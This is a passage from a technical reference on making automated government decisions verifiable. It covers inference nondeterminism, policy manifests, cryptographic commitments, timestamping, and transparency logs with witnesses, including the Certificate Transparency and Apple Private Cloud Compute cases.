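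The table gives their results for a language model with 4 billion parameters (weights) on one type of GPU. Their reference was 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than any of the formats listed.

| Arithmetic | Decisions changed, out of 204,204 | GPU cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32, a faster format that rounds more | 41 | $9.81 |
| 16-bit | 586 | $5.63 |
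| 8-bit | 3,654 | $12.40 |

The 16-bit and 8-bit runs also changed other parts of the software, and the 8-bit run rounded the weights, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the counts in those rows. The model was close to guessing on the hospital records. The counts therefore measure how easily decisions change, and don't show that anyone was worse off.

The hardware also affected which cases changed. TF32 changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, but only 38 percent of the cases that changed on either GPU changed on both. In a separate test with a larger model, an 8-bit setup selected 54 percent of people, compared with 45 percent for strict 32-bit arithmetic at the same threshold. An operator could therefore select many more people without changing the threshold, which is a strong reason to record the number format in the manifest. Zhang and Chu note that New York City's rules on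 bias audits, US guidance to banks on model risk and US guidance on changes to medical devices all omit numerical precision.

Simpler models largely avoid the problem. Decision trees and logistic regression gave the same decisions whenever Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic. Many medical risk scores just add small whole numbers, which computers can do exactly.

### Making decisions repeatable

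An operator can deal with this variation by removing it, by allowing for it, or by recording enough to trace it.

Deterministic execution means running a system so that the same inputs always give the same result. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. 32-bit arithmetic also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found almost no variation with it across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The extra cost matters to a company making billions of decisions but hardly to a benefits agency. At Zhang and Chu's prices, strict 32-bit arithmetic would cost about $1.70 for 40,000 claims, compared with about 40 cents for TF32,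 not counting model loading time.

Exact repetition may still require the same hardware and software versions, and an appeal can arrive years after the operator has replaced its machines. The manifest should therefore record the processor and its driver, the number formats, the versions of the engine and its libraries, and the batching settings. These details are easy to miss. None of Zhang and Chu's records was complete by their own definition, because they hadn't recorded one of the library versions.

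The operator could instead accept a rerun if its score is within a stated tolerance of the original. This works for most cases but fails near the threshold. If the invented agency allowed a difference of 0.001, a claim that scored 0.7004 originally and 0.6996 on the rerun would be within the tolerance, yet the agency would investigate it on one score and not the other. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 80 of the 40,000 claims would fall within 0.001 of the threshold. The agency needs a rule for these claims, such as recalculating their scores in strict arithmetic or giving the claimant the benefit of the doubt, so that it can't rerun a claim until it gets the answer it wants.

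Recording intermediate values helps an overseer find where a rerun departed from the original. The agency might save each claim's exact score, and an operator using a language model might save the full text of each answer. The overseer can then check the last step exactly, by comparing the score with the threshold or finding the recommendation in the text. But the operator produced these values itself, so they don't show that the earlier steps were right. To check those steps, someone has to rerun them on a matching system.

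Whichever method operators choose, they should promise that each person's outcome will stay the same, because individual outcomes can change even when the totals don't. Zhang and Chu had each setup flag the 10 percent of hospital cases with the highest scores. The 8-bit setup flagged the same number of cases as the reference, but 232 of them were cases the reference had not flagged.

### Policies that learn from each case

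Some systems adjust their model after every case. If the invented agency's model did this, it could go through 40,000 versions in a year, and the decision on the last claim would depend on all the earlier claims and the order they arrived in.

The agency could commit to the model's starting state and the rule for updating it, then log every update with the case that prompted it and the hash of the resulting model. An overseer could replay the log from the start up to a disputed decision. This would let the model keep adapting, but checking it would be laborious. To review one claimant's decision, the overseer would need data about everyone who came before. If the agency had to delete one person's file, the replay would fail at that point, and small rounding differences could build up over successive updates.

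Saving copies of the model along the way shortens the replay. If the agency saved a copy after every claim, a year's copies would take up about 40 gigabytes for a one-megabyte model and 320 terabytes for a language model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each.

A fixed update rule also leaves the operator some control through the data the model learns from. The agency decides whom to investigate, and the model is trained on the results. If officials search one district harder, they will find more fraud there, and the district's scores may rise even though the update rule works as the agency described. The log should therefore record why the agency investigated each case, including any that officials picked by hand.

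The alternative is to freeze the model for fixed periods. The agency could train a new version in the background and release it on the first of each month. Every decision between releases would use the same file, and an overseer could check a claim without anyone else's data. However, the model can be up to a month out of date, and a flaw remains until the next release unless the agency allows emergency releases. The agency could also train several candidates and release the one whose results it likes best, so it should decide beforehand how it will choose.

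A month's delay would seriously weaken a spam filter if spammers change tactics daily. For decisions about benefits, the delay usually does little harm, and freezing is the better choice.

### What a committed model shows about the law

When programmers turn a statute into code by hand, an overseer can compare the two. If the law sets an income limit, the same limit should appear in the program. A learned model is much harder to compare with the statute. Suppose the statute lets the hypothetical agency investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect an overpayment. The model may contain thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to "reasonable grounds". A commitment to the weights shows that the agency had settled on a way of scoring claims, but not that a score of 0.70 amounts to reasonable grounds.

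The commitment doesn't show where the model came from either. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost* that a dishonest supplier could build a model by hand or add training data it had no permission to use. Their zero-knowledge proof shows that a committed model came from running XGBoost, a popular method for building decision-tree models, on a committed dataset. Ordinary XGBoost training can give different results on different machines, so they wrote a version with more predictable arithmetic. Its accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original's.

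Even with such a proof, an overseer must ask whether the data suit the legal purpose. If the agency trained its model on past investigations, the model learned only from claims that inspectors had chosen to open, and it also learned any prejudice in those choices. Balan and colleagues found that existing methods could not fully verify how developers turn raw data into a training set. They also knew of no system that could verify every step from the data to the final answer.

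The bundle should therefore include a written explanation of what the model predicts, which records it learned from, and who decided that this prediction satisfies the statute. An overseer can reproduce a decision without that explanation, but a court would need it to judge whether the policy was lawful.

### The invented agency's manifest

The agency in the example uses a decision-tree model and no language model. Its manifest might look like this.

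| Entry | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| Case inputs | Definitions of the 30 fields it takes from each claim, when it copies them, and how it treats blanks |
| Program | Hashes of the source code and the compiled program, with build instructions |
| Model | Hash of the weights file |
| Threshold | Hash of a file containing 0.70 and the rule "investigate if the unrounded score is 0.70 or more" |
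| Lookup table | Hash of the January edition of average rents by district |
| Filter | Hash of the rule that removes duplicate claims before scoring |
| System prompt, retrieved documents, sampling settings | None |
| Software and hardware | Hash of an image of all installed software, the processor type and the number format |
| Override | Hash of a written rule: a supervisor may cancel an investigation for one of three listed reasons, but may not order one for a claim below the threshold |
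| Learning | None; the model stays the same until the agency records a new version |
| Origin | Hashes of the training data, the training program and the memo linking the score to the statute |

The word "unrounded" affects which claims the agency investigates. If the program rounded scores to two decimal places before comparing them, a claim scoring 0.696 would become 0.70 and the agency would investigate it. An overseer can test the entries marked "none" by rerunning the program. If it tries to contact a language model during the rerun, the manifest is wrong.

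Keeping the threshold in a separate file makes later comparisons easier. When the agency changes only the threshold, that file's hash changes while the model's hash stays the same, so an overseer can see that the scoring didn't change.

The agency can then hash the manifest itself to get a single value covering the whole bundle. If anyone alters a listed file, it no longer matches its entry, and updating the entry to match changes the manifest's hash. If a company supplies the model, the agency can list the hash of the company's own manifest in its manifest. Balan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of images and other media. In C2PA, a file's manifest lists its source files, each of which can have its own manifest.

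## Committing to the policy and proving the date

The manifest's hash is a single value that identifies the exact contents of the hypothetical agency's whole bundle. But if the agency publishes the hash unmodified, an outsider may be able to work out a secret threshold from it.

If the outsider has everything in the bundle except the threshold file, perhaps because the agency published its code and model, they can find the threshold by trying every possible value, without reversing the hash. The agency writes its threshold with two decimal places, so there are only 101 candidates, from 0.00 to 1.00. The outsider writes a version of the file for each, puts each file's hash into a copy of the manifest, and hashes the 101 manifests. One result will match the published value, and a laptop can find it in a fraction of a second.

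### How a commitment hides the policy and fixes it

The remedy is to mix a random value into the hash. Cryptographers write the general scheme as *c* = Commit(*m*; *r*). Here *m* is the manifest, *r* is the random value that serves as the key, and *c* is the commitment that the agency publishes. The scheme needs two properties, which Balan and colleagues define informally:

- **Hiding:** *c* reveals nothing about *m*. In a stricter version, an attacker who chooses two manifests and receives a commitment to one of them can't do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling which.
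- **Binding:** nobody can open *c* to a different manifest. More exactly, nobody can feasibly find two different manifests *m* and *m′*, with random values *r* and *r′*, such that Commit(*m*; *r*) = Commit(*m′*; *r′*).

Hiding protects the agency's secrets from outsiders, and binding protects claimants from the agency. An ordinary hash function can provide both, as follows.

1. The agency finishes the manifest *m* and stops editing it. Even an extra space would change the hash.
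2. It draws *r*, a string of 256 random bits, from a generator designed for cryptography.
3. It puts *r* in front of *m* and hashes the two together with SHA-256, a public standard: *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by". The result is 64 characters long in the usual notation.
4. It publishes *c*, and stores *r*, *m* and all the listed files.
5. To open the commitment, it hands over *r*, *m* and the files. The checker recalculates the hash, compares it with *c*, and then compares each file with its entry in the manifest.

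The outsider with 101 candidate thresholds now has to guess *r* as well, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values. To cheat, the agency would need one manifest with a threshold of 0.70 and another with 0.65 that lead to the same *c*. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about ten million years at a trillion trillion attempts a second.

This assumes that the hash function has no hidden weakness. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, point out that people who sign documents want a secure method for their own protection, but someone who wants to falsify a date may prefer a weak hash function. The overseer or the law should therefore specify which hash function to use.

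The agency can also undo the protection by choosing an *r* that is easy to guess or by reusing one. If *r* were the time of day in seconds, an outsider would have 86,400 values to try with each threshold, or about 8.7 million combinations, which a laptop could test quickly. Each commitment also needs a fresh *r*, because opening a commitment reveals its *r*. If two versions of the policy shared the same *r*, an outsider who had seen the first opened could find the threshold in the second by trying all 101 possibilities.

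A similar leak can occur if the agency opens its manifest in court but asks to keep the threshold file sealed. Anyone who sees the manifest can hash 101 versions of that short file and compare the results with the file's entry. To prevent this, the agency can replace the plain hash of any easily guessed file with a separate commitment that has its own random value. That would also let the agency reveal the threshold to a claimant without revealing the model.

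### Ways to prove the date

The agency can calculate a commitment in March and write "January" beside it, so evidence of the date has to come from outside the agency. The usual methods differ in what a checker has to trust and in how precisely they show when the commitment was made.

| Method | What a checker has to trust | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or official gazette | That nobody can replace the copies in libraries and private hands | One day |
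| Timestamping authority | The authority's honesty, its clock and the security of its signing key | About a second |
| Linked timestamps | That other customers' certificates, or published summaries of them, survive | The interval between neighbouring requests |
| Public blockchain | That no group can rewrite the chain faster than everyone else extends it | Up to a few hours on Bitcoin |

Kroll and colleagues suggest printing commitments in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A 64-character commitment fits in a small advertisement, and libraries in many places will keep copies of the page. A government agency that relies on a government gazette should make sure libraries outside the government keep copies too.

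Many operators can share one advertisement. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) describe how a computer can hash the submitted values in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value remains for the newspaper to print. Each participant keeps the value paired with its own entry and the value paired with each later hash derived from that entry, and can use them to recalculate the printed value. With 1,024 entries, each participant has to keep only ten of these values.

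A timestamping authority is faster. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the common procedure, an internet standard known as RFC 3161. The agency sends the authority a hash of its commitment. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. The agency checks that the token contains the right hash and a plausible time. The agency doesn't have to reveal its policy, and anyone can later verify the signature.

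The weak point is the signing key, because whoever holds it can sign a token for any date. Adams and colleagues warn that if someone steals the key, nobody can trust tokens signed with it, although the authority's records may help to separate real tokens from backdated ones. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys. An agency that publishes a few policy versions a year could do this with very little extra effort.

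Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that couldn't backdate a document even if it tried. Their solution was to link each certificate to the one before it. When the service receives the *n*th request, it signs a certificate

*Cₙ* = (*n*, *tₙ*, *idₙ*, *yₙ*, *Lₙ*),

where *tₙ* is the time, *idₙ* identifies the customer, *yₙ* is the hash that the customer submitted, and *Lₙ* is the link:

*Lₙ* = (*tₙ₋₁*, *idₙ₋₁*, *yₙ₋₁*, *H*(*Lₙ₋₁*)).

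The link contains the details of the previous request and a hash, *H*, of the previous link, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. If the agency asks in March for a certificate dated January, the service can't issue one, because other customers already have the January certificates that should contain the agency's hash, and those certificates don't contain it. The service can't issue a certificate for a future date either, because the certificate would have to include requests that haven't arrived yet.

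The service could still invent a chain of false customers and certificates so long that a challenger gives up before reaching a real one. Periodically printing the latest link in a newspaper prevents this, because a false chain won't lead to the printed value. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme relies on secure hash functions and on the continued availability of certain hash values, so someone has to keep the newspapers or the certificates.

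They also designed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash determines which users must sign and date it, so the submitter can't choose them. If half of all users would help with a forgery and each document needed 100 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10³⁰ hashes, on average, to draw 100 accomplices. But the scheme requires a large group of users who answer promptly, and most agencies would find it easier to pay an authority.

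Public blockchains use the same kind of linking. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law body, explains that each block of data contains a summary of the previous block, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to redo every later block and get the new version accepted before others add to the chain. That isn't realistic in a large network. The agency could put its commitment in a Bitcoin transaction without relying on any single company or government. The date would be less exact, because whoever assembles a block records its time, and Bitcoin's rules allow that time to be off by an hour or two.

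A timestamp's legal status may matter more than these technical differences. EU law distinguishes "qualified" timestamps, which come from approved providers, from all others. *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, an article of the EU rules that the UK has kept, requires courts to presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the presumption applies throughout the EU. A court cannot reject another timestamp merely because it is unqualified, but the party relying on it has to persuade the court that it is reliable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* sets standards that providers can follow to qualify, including certified hardware for the signing key and a yearly test in which specialists try to break into the system.

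EU law makes a similar presumption about the order of entries in a qualified electronic ledger. But approved providers must create and manage the ledger, a condition reproduced in Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024). A blockchain that anyone can join is unlikely to meet this condition. A European agency that expects to have to prove its dates in court should therefore get a qualified timestamp and treat a blockchain entry as a supplement.

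### Keeping an old date believable

A claimant may challenge a decision many years after the agency made the commitment. By then, the signing key may have expired and the hash function may no longer be secure. The 2001 standard mentions MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since found ways to produce two different files with the same hash under each of them.

An operator can renew a timestamp by getting a new one, made with stronger methods, before the old methods fail. The new timestamp has to cover the document and the old certificate together. It then shows that this particular document already existed, with that certificate, while forging either was still infeasible. Haber and Stornetta first proposed timestamping only the old certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this. The old certificate contains only a hash of the document, so once someone can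 make two documents with the same hash, the certificate fits both.

The invented agency can renew its commitment without revealing its policy. It puts the manifest, the old random value and the old token in a file, commits to that file using a stronger hash function and a fresh random value, and gets a timestamp for the new commitment. The renewal is worth little if the agency waits until after a successful attack on the old hash function.

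### Putting the records in order

Bayer and colleagues state the principle behind all these methods. To show that a document existed before some moment, its owner has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the printing of its hash. Showing that a document was created after some moment requires the document to mention something that nobody could have predicted before then.

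A decision receipt can use the second half of this principle. It is a record, given for one decision, that names the policy version and commits to the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the invented agency puts its commitment *c* on every receipt. Let *P* be the time when it finished the manifest, *C* the time when it calculated *c*, *T* the time when the authority signed the token, and *R* the time when it made a particular receipt. Then:

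- *P* ≤ *C*, because the agency can't hash a manifest that it hasn't finished.
- *C* ≤ *T*, because the token depends on *c*.
- *C* ≤ *R*, because the receipt contains *c*, and nobody could have guessed *c* before the agency calculated it.

It follows that *P* ≤ *C* ≤ *R*, so the policy existed before the receipt. The argument doesn't use the agency's clock, so it would hold even if every date the agency wrote on its own files were false.

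These three steps don't show that the receipt came after the timestamp. The agency knew *c* before it sent anything to the authority, so it could have prepared receipts before getting the timestamp. It can prove the order by copying the whole token onto each receipt. Only the authority could have produced the token's signature, so a receipt that contains it must be later than the token, and *T* ≤ *R*.

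The claimant can establish the latest date the agency could have made the receipt by keeping proof of when it arrived, such as an email held by an independent provider. If the authority signed the token on 8 January and the receipt arrived on 10 March, the policy was complete by 8 January and the agency made the receipt between those dates. The claimant still needs evidence that the agency applied that policy, which a later section covers.

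### Cases the operator has already seen

The order of the records doesn't show what the agency knew when it wrote the policy. The records would still be in the right order if the agency had already read the claims when it committed to its threshold on 8 January.

To rule this out, the agency has to commit to the policy before it starts accepting claims. If it accepts claims from 1 February, a commitment timestamped 8 January precedes all of them. Many benefits agencies accept claims all year, so their manifests should give a start date later than the timestamp and cover only claims that arrive on or after that date. Claims already waiting should stay under the earlier version.

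An overseer may also doubt the dates on the claims, since the agency records when they arrive. The agency can apply the principle from Bayer and colleagues here too, by printing the timestamp token, or a short code taken from its signature, on the new application form. A form with either one can't have existed before the timestamp, so the agency can't have read the completed form before then.

The agency may still have known what the form would say. Most of this year's claimants may have claimed last year, and the corrupt tax authority that Kroll and colleagues imagine only has to guess what its targets will report. Haber and Stornetta also acknowledge that if any time may pass between creating a document and timestamping it, their timestamp is evidence only that nobody backdated the document. An auditor should therefore ask what data the agency already held on the date of the commitment.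 If it held files on most of the claimants, the auditor should check the opened policy for odd combinations of conditions that fit very few people.

### Several commitments, of which the operator opens one

An agency that wants to choose its threshold later can make 101 binding commitments in January, one for each possible threshold, and get a valid timestamp for each. If a claimant who scored 0.67 appeals in December, the agency can open the commitment to 0.65 to justify the investigation. If a journalist then asks why it never investigated an official's cousin who scored 0.72, it can open the commitment to 0.75.

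A timestamping authority won't notice if an agency submits many commitments. The standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length, or to name the customer in the token. These rules protect privacy, but they also prevent a token from showing how many others the same customer bought. Publication in a newspaper doesn't reveal the number either. With the tournament method, one printed value can cover thousands of commitments, and the agency could have submitted all of them.

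Tokens on the receipts make the trick harder, because the agency has to choose a commitment when it issues each receipt. But it could still put different commitments on different claimants' receipts. Each receipt would be valid, and the claimants would discover the difference only by comparing receipts.

The remedy is to allow only one numbered commitment for each policy and period. The agency publishes *c* in a designated place beside a label such as "Claims investigation policy, number 7, for claims received from 1 February". It also puts the label inside the manifest, so that it can't later attach the commitment to another programme or period. A law or the agency's published procedure should specify in advance that only commitments in this series count, so that the other 100 are disregarded even if their timestamps are valid.

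Each new manifest should also include the previous commitment. Bayer and colleagues recommend linking entries in sequence where their exact order matters, as in a laboratory notebook. Scientists number the pages of these notebooks and leave none blank for much the same reason. An auditor can then look for missing numbers, two commitments with the same number, and overlapping periods. These checks work only if everyone sees the same series, so the designated place should be a transparency log with independent witnesses.

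The auditor should also ask the agency to open every commitment in the series, including those it replaced after a week or never used. An agency that opens only the versions it chooses may be hiding a policy it applied to somebody. Once a version is out of use, the law could require the agency to open it to the overseer by a fixed date, even if no one has complained.

A single commitment can also cover more than one policy. The manifest might list thresholds of 0.65 and 0.70 and leave the choice to a supervisor, or include two models without saying which to use. Binding doesn't prevent this, because the agency did commit to the ambiguous text. The auditor will find the ambiguity when trying to rerun decisions from the bundle, but by then the agency may have used the bundle for a year. It is better for someone to check it at the start.

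### Commitments that nobody can open

The agency could also publish 64 random characters and call them a commitment. Nobody could tell until someone asked the agency to open it. Kroll and colleagues compare commitments to moves in the board game Diplomacy, which players write in secret and reveal together. A player can write down an impossible move, or gibberish, so the game depends on a game master who checks what players wrote.

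When an operator can't open a commitment, outsiders can't tell why. The operator may never have had a policy, may have destroyed the key because the policy was embarrassing, or may have lost the key by accident. An honest agency that keeps its manifest but loses the 32 bytes of *r* can't prove that the manifest is the right one, for the same reason that an outsider can't guess the threshold. The agency also can't prove it after saving the manifest in a slightly different format and discarding the original.

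The agency can best protect against all of these by depositing the opening with a third party, such as a court registry, an auditor or a notary, on the day it publishes the commitment. The third party recalculates *c* from the deposited manifest and random value, checks the listed files against the manifest, and signs a statement that the commitment opens. It can also rerun a few test cases, which would expose a missing file or an ambiguous threshold before the policy affects anyone.

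Haber and Stornetta considered and rejected proving dates by depositing documents. The depositary could read the documents, lose or damage them, or conspire with the customer to lie about the date. A commitment removes some of these problems, because the depositary can't alter the manifest without causing a mismatch with *c*, and the date comes from the timestamp. The depositary can still lose or leak the file. The agency might use two depositaries to guard against loss, but it would then have to share its secret with both.

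An agency that doesn't want any outsider to read its policy can deposit an encrypted copy and divide the decryption key among five bodies so that any three of them can recover the key. But then nobody can check at the time of deposit that it contains a usable policy. For a benefits agency with an official overseer, an ordinary deposit that the overseer can inspect is simpler and gives better evidence. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets might instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows how to open the commitment.

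An operator who withholds the opening also has to face a penalty. When a party fails to produce evidence, courts have long drawn an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. Kroll and colleagues cite a US federal rule on lost electronic records as a model. If a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve the records and intended to deprive the other side of them, the court may presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

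That rule would often not help a claimant, because it is difficult to prove what an agency intended when it lost a key, and the court may decline to make the presumption even with that proof. A law on automated decisions could set a stricter test, under which an operator who can't open a numbered commitment within, say, thirty days loses the benefit of it, whatever the reason. For the claimant who scored 0.67, the court would presume that the threshold was higher than 0.67 and that the committed policy gave no ground for investigating her.

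Such a rule could be harsh on an agency that lost its key in a fire, and it would let a disgruntled employee cause serious damage by deleting one small file. A deposit largely solves these problems, because an agency that loses its copy of the opening can get another from the depositary. An agency that refused to make a deposit has less reason to complain about the presumption.

The presumption also has to suit the decision. Calling off an investigation does limited harm if the presumption is wrong, but wrongly presuming that an applicant qualified for a licence to practise medicine could endanger patients. In that case, it is better to have a person who had no part in the first decision make a new one, at the operator's expense.

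## Publishing commitments so that everyone sees the same record

The numbered series of commitments has to be public, and the simplest place to publish it is the agency's own website. But a web server can tell visitors apart by their network addresses and send them different pages. Suppose the agency makes two commitments in January, both labelled policy number 7, one to a threshold of 0.70 and the other to 0.65, and gets a genuine timestamp for each. It lists the first on the page it shows the regulator and the second on the page it shows everyone else. It then uses the 0.65 threshold to choose which claims to investigate. Claimants' receipts match the public list, but when the regulator opens the commitment on its list, it finds a threshold of 0.70. Neither list has a gap or a duplicate, so nobody notices unless a claimant and the regulator compare their 64-character strings for policy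 7.

Showing different versions of the record to different people is called equivocation, or a split view. A transparency log with independent witnesses makes equivocation much harder and leaves signed evidence if it happens.

### A log with eight entries

Most transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs and was devised by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle in the 1970s. Bayer and colleagues used the same pairwise hashing so that one newspaper notice could cover many documents. Transparency logs adapt the method to a list that keeps growing. In the small log below, the eight entries, *e1* to *e8*, come from several agencies, and *e3* is the invented agency's commitment.

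```
                       root
                /                \
           h1234                  h5678
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
     |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
     e1   e2   e3   e4      e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Here *h3* is the hash of entry 3, *h34* is the hash of *h3* followed by *h4*, and so on up to the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. From time to time the log's operator signs a short statement giving the number of entries, the root and the time.

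A claimant who has the signed root and the agency's commitment doesn't need the other seven entries to check that the commitment is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of *h4*, *h12* and *h5678*, and the claimant's software does the rest:

1. It hashes the commitment to get *h3*.
2. It hashes *h3* with *h4* to get *h34*.
3. It hashes *h12* with *h34* to get *h1234*.
4. It hashes *h1234* with *h5678* and compares the result with the signed root.

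To make a missing commitment appear to be in the log, the operator would have to find other values that hash to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Logs also prefix entries with one marker and pairs of hashes with another before hashing them, so that a cheat can't present *h3* and *h4*, joined together, as an entry.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The agency would take about 26 years to fill such a log if it entered a receipt for each of its 40,000 yearly claims. The tree has little benefit for a log that holds only the agency's policy versions, a few each year, because anyone can download the whole list. It becomes useful when many operators share a log or when each decision gets an entry.

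### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log under one particular root, so it doesn't stop the operator from replacing an old entry and signing a new root for the altered list. To catch that, a reader who kept an earlier root can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the later log begins with all the entries in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

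Suppose the claimant saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of *h1234* followed by *h56*. After the log grows to eight entries, the operator sends *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. The claimant's software hashes *h1234* with *h56* and checks that the result matches the saved root. It then hashes *h56* with *h78* to get *h5678*, hashes *h1234* with *h5678*, and checks the result against the new root. Both checks use the same *h1234* and *h56*, which fix the first six entries and their order. If the operator had replaced *e3*, the altered log would have a different *h1234*, and no set of hashes would pass both checks.

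Consistency proofs are about as small as inclusion proofs. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, one needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### How witnesses expose a split history

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and sign the roots of both, giving the regulator valid proofs for one and the public valid proofs for the other. Once the two histories differ, the operator can never rejoin them, because no consistency proof leads from one to the other. It has to keep each reader permanently on the branch they were first shown. If two readers on different branches ever compare their roots, they will have two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, which proves the fraud.

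Readers rarely compare the roots they receive, so it is safer to have log witnesses check for conflicting versions. A witness is an independent party, such as a court registry or a university, that stores the last root it signed. Whenever the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. Readers' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If the invented agency gets a witness to sign the regulator's version, the same witness will refuse to sign the public version, because the agency can't supply a consistency proof between the two versions.

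How many signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures, two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures in total, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, if readers require three signatures, one corrupt witness is enough to get two conflicting roots accepted. If they require four, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses, but the log stalls if two honest ones are offline. For an agency that changes its policy a few times a year, a day's delay does no harm, so the stricter requirement is better.

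Readers must know in advance which witnesses count, or the operator could invent its own. A witness checks only that no earlier entry in the log has been removed or changed. It will sign a root that covers gibberish, or two commitments with the same policy number, so someone else has to read the entries and object to any that are wrong.

### Web certificates

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and any authority that browsers trust can technically issue one for any site. In 2011, intruders at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, made a false certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no way to know about the certificate until a user encountered it. Google engineers responded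 by designing public logs where site owners could look for certificates they hadn't ordered.

In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a brand of Symantec, a large certificate authority. Symantec said that its staff had made it for testing, and its first review counted 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. Google then found more by searching the logs for a few minutes. A second review by Symantec added 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. There was no sign that anyone had used the google.com certificate against the public, but outsiders could use the logs to show, without Symantec's cooperation, that its first count was badly wrong. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and after further problems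 Chrome stopped trusting the company's old certificates in 2018.

Google could find the first certificate because Chrome's rules already called for authorities to log certificates of that premium type. In 2015, authorities didn't have to log most other certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates that don't come with signed promises from logs to include them. Apple's Safari has a similar rule, so authorities have to log their certificates if they want them to work in these browsers.

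A log's promise to add a certificate is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof. Logs have typically had up to 24 hours after the promise to add the certificate, and a browser may accept it in the meantime. A program could decide all of the invented agency's claims in that time, so the agency should wait for an inclusion proof before using a new policy.

Accidents can break a log too. In 2021, one wrong bit in a stored hash left a log run by the certificate company DigiCert unable to produce proofs that matched its signed root. Outside observers noticed, and DigiCert had to stop using the log for new certificates. An agency needs a plan for this kind of failure, such as entering each commitment in two logs run by different operators.

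### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies the idea to software that runs on its own servers. Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records a hash of each production software release, including the operating system and applications, in an append-only log. A user's device uses attestation to check what each server is running, then encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. If Apple quietly installed an unlisted release on a server, users' devices would not send requests to that server.

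The log records software releases but not individual requests or answers. Apple promised to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates came out first. So for up to 90 days, an outsider may know that a release exists and that Apple can't swap it, but be unable to inspect it. A claimant is in the same position while waiting for an agency to open a commitment it has published.

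Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, and in October 2024 it opened its inspection tools to everyone. Researchers can use them to list the logged releases, check the log's consistency, download a release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple also published the source code of some components and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. It is less clear how much outsiders have actually verified. The arrangement is still a good model for a benefits agency in one respect, because the user's device does the checking automatically before it sends any data.

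### A general standard for logs

Certificate Transparency handles one kind of document. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a more general design as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The system was designed with software suppliers in mind, but its log works the same way whatever its entries contain, so it could also hold an agency's policy commitments.

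An issuer, here the agency, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own acceptance rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. This receipt proves that the log contains the statement, and is separate from a claimant's decision receipt. The service may release the receipt only after it has registered the statement, which avoids the gap between promising to log a statement and logging it. Anyone can then check the receipt without contacting the service. If a document is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can instead sign a hash of it or, in the agency's case, the commitment.

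The service also makes decisions under a policy when it accepts or rejects entries, and SCITT's requirements for it are much like those this reference recommends for agencies. The service must register its acceptance rules in its own log and apply the version it registered most recently. It can change the rules at any time, but it must give auditors enough information to repeat the checks it made on every entry under the rules then in force. If the service rejected an agency's commitment, the agency could therefore find out whether the service had followed its own rules.

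Each statement names its issuer and subject, so readers can find everything the agency has registered under a subject such as "claims investigation policy". To amend a statement, the agency registers a new one under the same subject, and the old one stays in the log.

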